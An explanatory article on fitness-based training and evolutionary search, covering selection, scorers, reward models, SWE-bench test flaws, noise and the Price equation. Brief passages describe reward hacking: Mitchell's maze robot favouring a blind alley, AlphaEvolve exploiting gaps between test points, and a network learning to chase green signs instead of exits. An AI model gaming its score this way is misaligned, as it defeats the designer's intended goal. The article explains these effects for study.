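# Fitness-based training and evolutionary search in machine learning

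## The loop of scoring, selecting and changing candidates

Fitness-based training is a group of machine-learning methods that improve a solution by trying versions of it, scoring each one by how well it does, and using the scores to decide what to try next. They include genetic algorithms, which breed bit strings or other encoded solutions; evolution strategies, which adjust lists of real numbers; reinforcement learning, which makes a model's well-rewarded outputs more probable; and recent systems in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic test scores the results. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, belongs alongside them because it also changes a solution in response to a score.

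These fields use different terms for similar procedures. A *candidate* is one possible solution under test, such as a bit string, a program, a set of network weights or a model's answer to a question. The *scorer* gives each candidate a number. Researchers in evolutionary computing call the scorer a fitness function and the number *fitness*, while those in reinforcement learning call the number the *reward*. Both groups try to maximise it. People who train neural networks usually minimise a *loss* instead, which is the same as maximising its negative. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, also treat maximising and minimising an objective as equivalent. The candidates that a method holds or samples in one round form the *population*, and each round is a *generation*.

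Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, give the general scheme of an evolutionary algorithm in a few lines of pseudocode, which come to this:

1. Make a starting population at random and score every candidate in it.
2. Pick parents from the population, favouring those with better scores.
3. Make new candidates from the parents, by changing one parent at random (mutation), by mixing two parents (recombination), or both.
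4. Score the new candidates and let them replace some of the old ones.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when time runs out or a good enough candidate turns up.

Mutation and recombination are *variation operators*. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a higher score raises a candidate's chance of shaping the next round. Eiben and Schoenauer class evolutionary algorithms as generate-and-test, or trial-and-error, methods. They distinguish them from other methods in that class because they process many candidates at once and can combine information from two of them. Gradient descent follows the same cycle of proposing, scoring, feeding back and repeating, but it carries only one candidate forward and calculates how to change it.

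### Two rounds by hand

In a small example, the candidates are strings of eight bits and the scorer counts the ones, so the best possible score is 8. The population holds four strings. In each round, the two best strings stay, and each produces one copy in which each bit has a 1/8 chance of flipping. A copy has one flipped bit on average, but about 34% of copies are identical to the parent, 39% have exactly one flipped bit, and the rest have two or more. The table shows one possible run.

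| Population | String | Where it came from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A: 01100010 | random | 3 |
| | B: 10110100 | random | 4 |
| | C: 00010001 | random | 2 |
| | D: 11011010 | random | 5 |
| After round 1 | D: 11011010 | kept | 5 |
| | B: 10110100 | kept | 4 |
| | E: 11111010 | copy of D, bit 3 flipped | 6 |
| | F: 10100100 | copy of B, bit 4 flipped | 3 |
| After round 2 | E: 11111010 | kept | 6 |
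| | D: 11011010 | kept | 5 |
| | G: 11111011 | copy of E, bit 8 flipped | 7 |
| | H: 01011110 | copy of D, bits 1 and 6 flipped | 5 |

The average score rises from 3.5 to 4.5 and then to 5.75 because step 2 keeps the good copies and discards the bad ones. Mutation alone would tend to move any string back towards four ones. A string with five ones has five places where a flip lowers the score and three where it raises it, so its copy scores a quarter of a point lower on average. For a string with seven ones, the average drop is three quarters of a point.

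Selection can also remove useful variety, as is already visible after two rounds. All four strings in the last population descend from D. String B is gone, although it had a one in position 6, the only position where the leader, G, still has a zero. H has since gained a one there by chance. Eiben and Schoenauer describe selection as pushing towards quality while reducing variety, which variation restores by pushing towards novelty. An evolutionary algorithm needs a balance of the two.

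A different sequence of random flips would have given a different table. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, writes that a typical run lasts 50 to 500 generations or more, and that two runs with different random numbers will generally differ in detail. Eiben and Schoenauer call the result of a single run meaningless. They advise making more than fifteen independent runs and reporting averages and spreads.

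### Origins

Bäck and colleagues trace the first work on this loop to the late 1950s, by Bremermann, Friedberg and Box among others, and say it stayed obscure for so long largely because powerful computers were lacking. In the 1960s three groups developed their own versions. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel tried to create artificial intelligence by evolving finite state machines (abstract devices that turn a sequence of input symbols into a sequence of output symbols), which he scored on how well each output predicted the next input. In Berlin, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, students at an institute of fluid mechanics, wanted to reduce drag. In 1964 they experimented with a foldable plate that should have ended up flat in a wind tunnel. It got stuck in an S-shape when they adjusted one variable at a time, and again when they used a simple gradient method. They succeeded by making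 small random changes and keeping only those that brought an improvement, a method that became the evolution strategy. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, developed the genetic algorithm in the same decade and set out its theory in his 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. According to *Adaptive Computation*, an article on his legacy, he wanted a general theory of adaptation that would inform biology as much as computer science, and practical optimisation was a bonus. The groups worked in near isolation until meetings in the early 1990s brought them together under the name of evolutionary computation.

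### What the score feeds back

The methods differ in how much of the score they use and in what they do with it. A problem with one adjustable number, *x*, shows the difference. Suppose the loss is (*x* − 3)², so the best setting is *x* = 3, and the search is currently at *x* = 1.

One way to proceed is to let the scores decide which candidates survive. The search tries 0.9 and 1.1, finds losses of 4.41 and 3.61, and keeps 1.1. It needs to know only which of the two did better. If the scorer had reported 441 and 361, or just "worse" and "better", the same candidate would have survived. The bit strings above worked in this way, and so did the wind-tunnel plate. (Some selection schemes in genetic algorithms do take the size of the score into account.)

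Another way is to average the perturbations, each weighted by its fitness. The perturbations are −0.1 and +0.1, and their fitnesses, which are the negated losses, are −4.41 and −3.61. Multiplying each perturbation by its fitness gives 0.441 and −0.361, which average 0.04. Dividing by the squared size of the perturbation, 0.01, gives 4. This is positive, so *x* should increase, and large, so the slope is steep. The search uses 0.9 and 1.1 only to estimate the slope, then discards them and moves *x* itself some distance in the direction of the average. Modern evolution strategies do this with random perturbations of very many parameters at once, so the average is only a noisy estimate of the slope.

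If the scorer is a formula, calculus gives the slope directly. The derivative of (*x* − 3)² is 2(*x* − 3), which equals −4 at *x* = 1, so the loss falls as *x* rises. This is the same slope that the two probes found, but calculating it requires no probes. (The two probes gave the exact slope only because this loss is a parabola.) Gradient descent uses the exact derivative, so it needs a differentiable loss. A wind tunnel does not supply one, and neither does a pass-or-fail test of a program.

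Schwefel compared an evolution strategy with a gradient method in his diploma thesis of March 1965, which *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* summarises. He assumed a physical object with *n* adjustable settings and no formula for its behaviour, so every score required a measurement. To estimate the slope, the gradient method measures the current position and then a small change in each setting. It therefore needs *n* + 1 measurements before each step of length *s*, and its progress per measurement is *s*/(*n* + 1). Schwefel's evolution strategy moved every setting down by one step, up by one step or not at all, each with probability 1/3, and kept the new position if it was better. Each attempt took one measurement. With two settings, on a smooth slope, the gradient method progresses about 0.333*s* per measurement and the evolution strategy about 0.342*s*. The evolution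 strategy's advantage grows with the number of settings. The strategy is also less sensitive to noise, because it uses only the order of two measurements, whereas an error in the measured values directly affects the gradient method's next step.

This result applies only when someone has to measure the slope one setting at a time. It does not apply to a neural network with a differentiable loss, because one backward pass computes the derivative for every weight, so the *n* + 1 measurements are not needed.

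### Sampling without feedback

*Independent sampling* removes the feedback from the loop. It draws *n* candidates from a fixed source, scores them and keeps the best. With language models this is usually called best-of-*n*, and the candidates are *n* answers to the same prompt. The score determines which candidate the user gets but doesn't affect what the source proposes next. Independent sampling therefore lacks the bias that evolutionary search develops. *Adaptive Computation* describes an evolutionary population as starting out as an independent sample from the space of all possible individuals, then becoming more and more biased towards regions of high fitness.

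Random sampling is the natural baseline for any method meant to learn from its scores, and it is hard to beat over short runs. The worked example scored eight strings in all, four at the start and two new ones in each round, and reached a best score of 7. Eight strings drawn at random would include one with at least seven ones about a quarter of the time. The advantage of mutating good candidates appears later in the search. A random string has a 1 in 256 chance of being all ones, however many strings came before it. A mutated copy of G becomes all ones if its one remaining zero flips and its seven ones don't, which has a probability of about 4.9%, or 1 in 20. Each extra bit in the string halves the random string's chance, while the chance for a copy that needs one last flip falls only in roughly inverse proportion to the length. Counting scored candidates is a reasonable way to compare how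 much computation the methods use, since Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that scoring takes up 99% of the computation in most real evolutionary problems.

Feedback helps only if the scores give some information about where to search. Suppose the scorer gave 1 to the string 11111111 and 0 to everything else. Strings A to D would all score 0, so the loop would choose the best two arbitrarily, even though D has five ones. It would do no better than independent sampling, and probably somewhat worse, because a third of the strings it scored would be exact copies of ones it had already tried.

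### The goal, the score and what a system pursues

Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem in the algorithm. Anything the designer wants but leaves out of the scorer has no effect on which candidates survive. This does no harm in the bit-string example, because the task is to get as many ones as possible and the scorer counts ones. In most tasks the scorer does not match the goal so exactly, so it helps to distinguish the *intended goal*, what the designer wants, from the *measured score*, what the scorer returns.

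One of Mitchell's examples shows how a high score can fail to reflect the intended goal. A robot has to travel from the entrance of a maze-like space to the exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so a candidate is a string of 200 bits. The designer runs the robot through the moves and counts the steps between its final position and the exit; fewer steps mean higher fitness. If the designer counts the steps along the corridors, the score matches the goal fairly well. If the designer counts them in a straight line through the walls, a sequence that ends in a blind alley right behind the exit scores better than one that gets halfway along the correct route, so selection will favour the blind alley. Getting a high score in a way that fails the intended goal is called *reward hacking*.

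A list of 200 bits is a fixed series of moves and does not pursue anything. In a different maze, the robot would make the same moves and run into walls. But a candidate can also be a neural network that takes in a view of the maze and chooses each move as it goes, so we can ask what it is steering towards. Suppose every training maze has a green sign over the exit. A network that heads for exits and one that heads for green signs would make the same moves and get the same scores, so selection on those scores could not favour either one. Even if the score matched the intended goal perfectly, the difference would show only in a maze where the sign is somewhere else.

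## How a candidate gets its score

Counting the ones in a bit string takes almost no time and always gives the right answer. Scorers for practical tasks are slower, and most of them sometimes give a candidate the wrong score.

### Tests and proof checkers

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. When the candidate is a software change, the scorer runs a set of unit tests, often in seconds or minutes, and returns either pass or fail, or the fraction of tests passed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for AI programming that works this way. Each problem is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the original code and should pass once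 the bug is fixed. The others already pass and should still pass after the change, which checks that it broke nothing else. A candidate succeeds only if it passes every test.

Tests can pass faulty code because their writers left cases out, or fail correct code because they demanded too much. A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter. It accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from fixed rules. The main risks are that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended and that nobody manages to write the proof in the formal language. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried formal checking on results from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs. A second AI system translated one proof into Lean. The proof, about sets of points that contain a line in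 every direction, was fairly elementary, and Lean's library already contained the necessary steps, which made the translation possible. The four-dimensional version involved elliptic curves and was too hard for the system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Developers of language models call a reward from a test or an answer check a *verifiable reward*. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes such rewards as deterministic, unlike models of human preference. In practice, a test's result can also depend on the software it runs on. OpenAI found that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail just because of the operating system or the Python version.

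### Simulators and other measuring programs

If the designer wants more or less of some quantity, the scorer can run the candidate and measure that quantity, as Mitchell's scorer does with the simulated robot in the maze. In most of the work by Georgiev and colleagues, the evaluator runs a search program for a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) and scores the best mathematical object the program finds. Running candidates takes computing time, which can be hours per candidate for AlphaEvolve.

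A simulator is inaccurate wherever it simplifies. A simulated robot, for example, may have no friction in its joints. A numerical check can test only finitely many points, so a function that should be positive everywhere might be positive at each tested point and negative in between. AlphaEvolve's search exploited this gap between test points.

The designer can also choose how finely the program measures. One AlphaEvolve problem is to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. A score that counts touching cylinders stays the same as two of them move closer together, until they touch. Georgiev and colleagues used a continuous score based on distances instead, and the search was faster and more successful.

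### Human ratings and reward models

No program can directly measure whether a summary is helpful or a picture attractive, so designers ask people. A rater either scores one answer or sees two and picks the better one. Picking is usually easier than scoring consistently. Each judgement takes seconds to hours. Raters also disagree, and they can miss errors in work they don't fully understand.

A *reward model* is a neural network that learns to imitate these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. A common training method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

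P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's score.

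A trained reward model scores answers far faster and more cheaply than a person can. But it learns the raters' biases and makes errors of its own, especially on answers unlike any that the raters compared. An intensive search tends to find such answers, and the score can then keep rising while quality falls, a problem called overoptimisation.

### Correct work that fails the test

OpenAI has twice audited the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. In 2024, it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on that set rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, so OpenAI checked whether flaws in the benchmark explained the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

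Of the audited problems, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The original programmer chose that name, and the description doesn't mention it, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails at the import, before the tests run.

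OpenAI had picked these problems because models failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number 82, or 16.4% of the 500. If none of the 82 could be solved, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, barely above the record at the time. But some models could pass such problems from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the software version that had introduced a parameter the tests required.

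OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents overseen by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all tasks), and engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

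The 80.3% must reflect errors in both directions. It corresponds to about 587 passes, but by the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks. Some of these may be correct solutions that happened to match a strict test, and others may be incomplete, since the engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that check too little. When strict tests supply the reward in training, a correct program can get the same zero as a useless one, and selection favours candidates that match the test writer's habits.

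### Several aims, one number

Most designers want a candidate to meet more than one aim. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (Jakob and Blume, 2014) compares the usual ways of combining aims. The simplest is a weighted sum. The designer rescales each measurement to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), chooses weights that sum to 1, multiplies each measurement by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a factory schedule scores 0.8 for speed and 0.6 for cost, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Its total is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74.

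Hard requirements can enter the score as penalties. A penalty function returns 1 if the schedule meets every deadline and falls towards 0 as the delays grow. The scorer multiplies the total score by this value, so a penalty of 0.5 would cut 0.74 to 0.37. Jakob and Blume prefer this to rejecting late schedules outright, because a slightly less late schedule then scores slightly better, and the search can work its way back to an acceptable one.

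A weighted sum lets strength in one aim make up for weakness in another, at a rate the designer has to fix in advance. It can also miss good compromises. For example, three candidates might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two aims, with weights that sum to 1. The third candidate is the only balanced one, but its total is always 0.45. At least one weight must be 0.5 or more, so one of the other two candidates always scores higher.

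Pareto ranking avoids setting weights. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. None of the three candidates above dominates another, so all three survive and a person chooses among them at the end. In one common scheme, candidates that no other candidate dominates get the top rank. The algorithm sets them aside, gives the next rank to those that none of the remaining candidates dominates, and repeats until all are ranked.

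Ranking candidates by dominance works best with few aims. If the aims are independent, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two aims, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. With ten aims, almost every candidate shares the top rank, so rank is little help in choosing between them. *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* (2021), a practical guide, therefore recommends merging some of the aims into a weighted sum when there are more than three. Jakob and Blume also see little point in mapping every trade-off when an organisation repeatedly solves the same kind of problem and already knows which trade-off it wants.

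### Ranks and z-scores

Many algorithms convert raw scores before using them. A *z-score* is the number of standard deviations by which a score is above or below the group's average. A rank keeps only a candidate's place in the order. The table shows four candidates with an average score of 20 and a standard deviation of 15.6.

| Raw score | Share of the total | z-score | Rank (4 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
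| 10 | 12.5% | −0.64 | 1 |
| 11 | 13.8% | −0.58 | 2 |
| 12 | 15.0% | −0.51 | 3 |
| 47 | 58.8% | 1.73 | 4 |

Some genetic algorithms choose parents in proportion to raw score. In this example, they would choose the last candidate nearly 59% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce its share to about 26% and almost eliminate selection pressure, although the candidates would be no different. The z-scores and ranks would stay the same. Ranks also limit the effect of a single extreme score. The best candidate would still have rank 4 if it had scored 13 or 47,000. However, ranks hide the size of a lead whether the lead is real or spurious.

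Both conversions discard how good the candidates are overall, so four terrible candidates can get the same numbers as four excellent ones. Z-scores also magnify small differences. If four scores differ only by measurement error, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes the error look like a substantial difference in quality. If all four scores are equal, there is nothing to learn from comparing them.

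Rescaling matters even more when a trainer adds several rewards together. If answers to a prompt vary by 0.5 on correctness and by 0.01 on style, correctness has fifty times the influence on a plain sum, whatever the designer intended. *GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each reward separately within the group of answers before adding them up. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) tested this on an image generator with two rewards, a learned model of people's preferences and a 0/1 checklist of whether the picture matched the prompt. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, but training on both with separate rescaling raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. The designer still has to choose how to weight the rescaled rewards, and equal weights are also a choice. *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies the procedure to designing molecules, sets all the weights to 1 by default.

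### The winner's score is partly luck

Scoring the same candidate twice often gives two different scores. A game may depend on dice, raters' judgments vary, and a language model samples its answers at random. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, the trainer never observes a model's true chance of solving a problem, only how many of a few attempts succeeded. A model with a true chance of 50% will succeed on two to six of eight attempts about 93% of the time.

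Picking the highest score turns this noise into an upward bias. Suppose 100 candidates have true qualities that follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and each measurement adds an independent error with the same distribution. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured score averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Only half of the variance in the scores comes from quality, so the winner's true quality averages half that, or about 1.77. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, and it appears even when each individual measurement is unbiased.

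Averaging four evaluations of each candidate halves the error. The standard deviation of the measured scores falls to 1.12, and 80% of their variance now comes from differences in quality. The winner's measured score is about 2.80 and its true quality is about 2.24, close to the 2.51 that error-free scoring would give.

That takes 400 evaluations. Using them to score 400 different candidates once each would produce a winner with a measured score of about 4.20 but a true score of only about 2.10. Anyone who compared the two searches by their top measured scores would pick the worse one. A compromise that uses fewer evaluations is to score every candidate once and retest the leaders. An unbiased estimate of the winner's quality requires new evaluations that weren't used to choose it.

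### How much a score can teach

Even a perfectly accurate score may contain little information. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a candidate passes with probability *p*, its result gives on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A pass/fail score gives an average of at most 1 bit of information per evaluation, which it reaches when 50% of candidates pass. It gives 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. For a random eight-bit string, a scorer that counts ones gives about 2.54 bits of information per evaluation, compared with about 0.04 for a scorer that rewards only 11111111.

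Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward gives a language model far less information per token (a word or piece of a word) than next-token prediction does. In *pre-training*, the model predicts each token in a body of text and then learns which one came next. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this provides at most about 16 bits per token, and probably about 3 for most of training, because text is fairly predictable. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes out a whole attempt, called an episode, and then gets at most one bit. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token for reasoning problems that take over 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth of a bit per token for long software tasks that take perhaps a million.

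Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same count to whole training runs. Its own run, with 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, could provide at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million episodes, which could provide at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, under two million tokens of pre-training text could provide as much, and Oxford AIGI assumes about ten trillion tokens for GPT-4.

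These figures are upper limits, and they don't measure how useful the information is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, argues that most of the bits in pre-training concern details irrelevant to any given task, while the reward concerns only success. That would explain why reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps, and why it does so only in models that are already capable, where a small change is enough.

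Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) offer some experimental support in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a language model with about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while training on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. But the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper lists 88.2% for the same model without training in a different set-up, so much of the improvement may come from giving answers in the expected form.

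*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) found that demonstrations worked far better than reinforcement learning. The task was to diagnose simulated faults in AI training runs, and an automatic checker gave partial credit. The original model scored 0.311 on the harder problems. Training on 1,200 correct examples raised the score to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning on the original model raised it only to 0.314. Fifteen steps is a short run, but the examples also contained the correct diagnoses, whereas the reward could only grade the diagnoses the model produced.

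## Selection, mutation and recombination in genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm uses fitness scores only to decide which candidates become parents and which survive. Mutation and crossover, which make the new candidates, do not use the scores. The selection rule therefore determines how much a difference in score matters.

### Choosing the parents

*Fitness-proportionate selection* gives each candidate a chance of becoming a parent equal to its share of the total score. It works like a roulette wheel that is spun once for each parent, with each candidate's slot sized by its score. *Rank selection* sorts the candidates by score and sets their chances by their place in the order. *Tournament selection* draws *s* candidates at random, makes the best of them a parent and repeats until there are enough parents. *Truncation selection* keeps a fixed top share of the population, such as the best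 half, and gives each candidate in it the same chance.

Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, give the usual formula for linear ranking. With *N* candidates ranked from *r* = 0 (worst) to *r* = *N* − 1 (best), the chance of each is

(2 − β)/*N* + 2*r*(β − 1)/(*N*(*N* − 1)).

β, which the designer sets between 1 and 2, is the average number of times the best candidate becomes a parent in *N* draws. The table shows the chance that each of four candidates is picked at each draw.

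| Score | Proportionate | Proportionate, after adding 100 to every score | Linear ranking, β = 1.5 | Tournament, *s* = 2 | Truncation, best half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.249 | 0.208 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.251 | 0.292 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.254 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |

As in the earlier example with 1,000 added points, the addition evens out the chances only under proportionate selection. Designers who want to keep proportionate selection can rescale the scores first. One method, sigma truncation, subtracts from each score a baseline a few standard deviations below the average. With a baseline two standard deviations below the average, scores of 101, 102, 103 and 104 give chances of about 0.08, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.42.

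Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* showed that linear ranking and tournaments of two have the same expected results if the designer matches their settings. Tournaments are easier to run on many processors at once, because each one needs only the scores of its own entrants, while ranking requires sorting the whole population. Tournaments also work without numerical scores if a judge can say which entrant is better.

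The chances in the table give averages, and the results in a small population can differ widely from them. In four spins of the roulette wheel, the candidate with a score of 4 should become a parent 1.6 times on average, but it has a 13% chance of never being selected. *Stochastic universal sampling* reduces this variation by spinning the wheel once and reading off four evenly spaced pointers, so the same candidate becomes a parent either once or twice. Mutation may still damage every copy. *Elitism* prevents the loss of the best candidate by carrying it, or the best few, unchanged into the next generation. The best score in the population then never falls, provided that the scorer is consistent. If the scorer is noisy, elitism can preserve a candidate that scored well only by chance, unless the algorithm scores it again.

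### Takeover time

*Takeover time* measures selection pressure when selection acts alone, without mutation or crossover. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds of selection until copies of the best candidate fill the population, starting from a single copy.

For tournaments, Goldberg and Deb's calculation is short. Let *q* be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best candidate. A tournament picks a parent from this share only if all *s* entrants come from it, which has probability *q*^*s*. After one generation the share is therefore *q*^*s* on average, and after *t* generations it is the starting share raised to the power *s*^*t*. The share starts at 1 − 1/*N*. Goldberg and Deb count the generations until it reaches 1/*N*, when one other candidate is left, and for large *N* the answer is approximately

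*t* = (ln *N* + ln ln *N*)/ln *s*.

With 100 candidates and tournaments of two, this gives (4.61 + 1.53)/0.69, or about 9 generations. Tournaments of four halve the time. Doubling the population to 200 adds only about one generation. Truncation is similarly fast. A set of lecture slides on evolutionary computing gives ln λ/ln(λ/μ) for a scheme that keeps μ candidates out of λ, or about 7 generations for the best 50 of 100.

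Proportionate selection takes far longer. Goldberg and Deb estimate about *N* ln *N* generations if the scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, or roughly 460 for a population of 100. At the start, the best candidate scores twice the average, so its copies double in a generation. Once the average has risen to 0.99, the best candidate's advantage is only 1%. Tournaments avoid this slowdown because the result depends only on which candidate scores higher, regardless of the margin.

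High selection pressure has a drawback too, because it can cause premature convergence. Goldberg and Deb also analysed Genitor, an algorithm that makes one new candidate at a time and replaces the worst one with it. At Genitor's strongest setting, the number of copies of the best candidate grows by a factor of about 7.4 in the time it takes to make *N* new candidates, compared with a factor of two in a generation of two-way tournaments. Goldberg and Deb found that this growth rate alone could explain Genitor's fast convergence, which its users had credited to the overlap between generations. They suspected that Genitor needed large or multiple populations because it converged prematurely.

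Takeover time roughly indicates how long selection has different candidates to choose between before the search depends on mutation for new variation. It does not measure the time needed to solve a problem, since the best candidate in the first population is rarely a solution.

### Which traits spread

Selection acts on whole candidates, so everything in a successful candidate gets copied, including parts that had nothing to do with its success. George Price, who had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory, found an equation that describes this exactly. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

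Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

Here *z* is any numerical trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. The relative fitness *w* is a candidate's number of offspring divided by the average number per candidate. Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents.

The first term, the covariance, is the part due to selection, and it is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second term covers transmission, including any systematic change that mutation makes in copying. The equation follows from the definitions alone. The offspring's average trait is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), because each parent is weighted in proportion to its number of offspring. Subtracting the parents' average, E(*z*), leaves E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*). Since *w* averages 1,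 E(*wz*) − E(*z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

Consider four strings of five bits, and a scorer that counts the ones in the first four positions and ignores the fifth:

| String | Score | Relative fitness *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 10000 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 11000 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 11100 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 11111 | 4 | 1.6 |

Only the best string has a one in the fourth position, which raises its score, or in the fifth, which does not affect it. Both ones have the same covariance with fitness, 1.6/4 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.15, so proportionate selection raises both from 25% of the population to an expected 40% in one generation. Without mutation or crossover they stay together, reaching 53% after two generations and about 95% after ten.

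Biologists call this *hitchhiking*. A harmful trait can hitchhike too. If the fifth bit lowered the score by half a point, the last string would still have the best score, 3.5, and its bits would still spread. Goldberg and Deb describe this in genetic algorithms, where a bit with a small effect can end up with the wrong value throughout the population because it happened to be beside bits with large effects.

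Mutation affects the second term. If each bit flips with probability 0.1 in copying, the expected share of ones at the fifth bit is 42% instead of 40%, because there are more zeros than ones to flip. Adding 100 to the scores affects the first term. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* uses a version of the equation in which fitness has to be divided by its average. Adding 100 leaves the covariance between raw score and trait at 0.375 but raises the average score from 2.5 to 102.5, so the expected increase falls from 15 percentage points to less than 0.4.

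We cannot tell from the equation which of the two ones helped. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, calls this kind of decomposition purely a description of change, which needs further assumptions to support causal claims. In the example, we could find out by flipping a single bit of 11111 and scoring the string again. Flipping the fourth bit lowers the score by one point, while flipping the fifth leaves it unchanged. A trait's high frequency among highly selected candidates is therefore weak evidence that the scorer rewarded it.

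Critics have called the Price equation empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. He accepts that it is an identity and cannot be used alone to make predictions, but he values it as a general definition of selection. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses it to write natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and most other learning algorithms in a common form. This form is useful for comparing algorithms, but it cannot show which one will find a better solution because it fits nearly all of them.

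### Mutation and crossover

The mutation rate *u* is the probability that each bit flips when a string is copied. If a string of *L* bits has one wrong bit, a copy corrects it and changes nothing else with probability *u*(1 − *u*)^(*L* − 1), which is highest when *u* = 1/*L*. For 100 bits, a rate of 1% gives a perfect copy about 37 times in 10,000. A rate of 5% gives about 3, because most copies break something, and a rate of 0.1% gives about 9, because most copies are identical to the parent. If several wrong bits have to change at once, the best rate is higher, at *k*/*L* for *k* wrong bits, although the chance of success is then very small.

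*Crossover*, the usual form of recombination in genetic algorithms, builds a new string from parts of two parents. One-point crossover cuts both parents at the same random place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Two-point crossover swaps the parents' segments that lie between two cuts. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent at random.

The eight-bit example in the first section ended with G, 11111011, which lacked only the sixth bit, and H, 01011110, which had it. One-point crossover cannot make the perfect string from these two, because both end bits must come from G and the sixth from H. Two-point crossover succeeds if the segment from H includes position 6 and leaves out position 3, where H has a zero. Six of the 21 possible inner segments do this, a 29% chance. Uniform crossover has a 1 in 16 chance of making the perfect string, because the parents differ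 in four places and the child must take the right bit at each. Mutating G has about a 1 in 20 chance.

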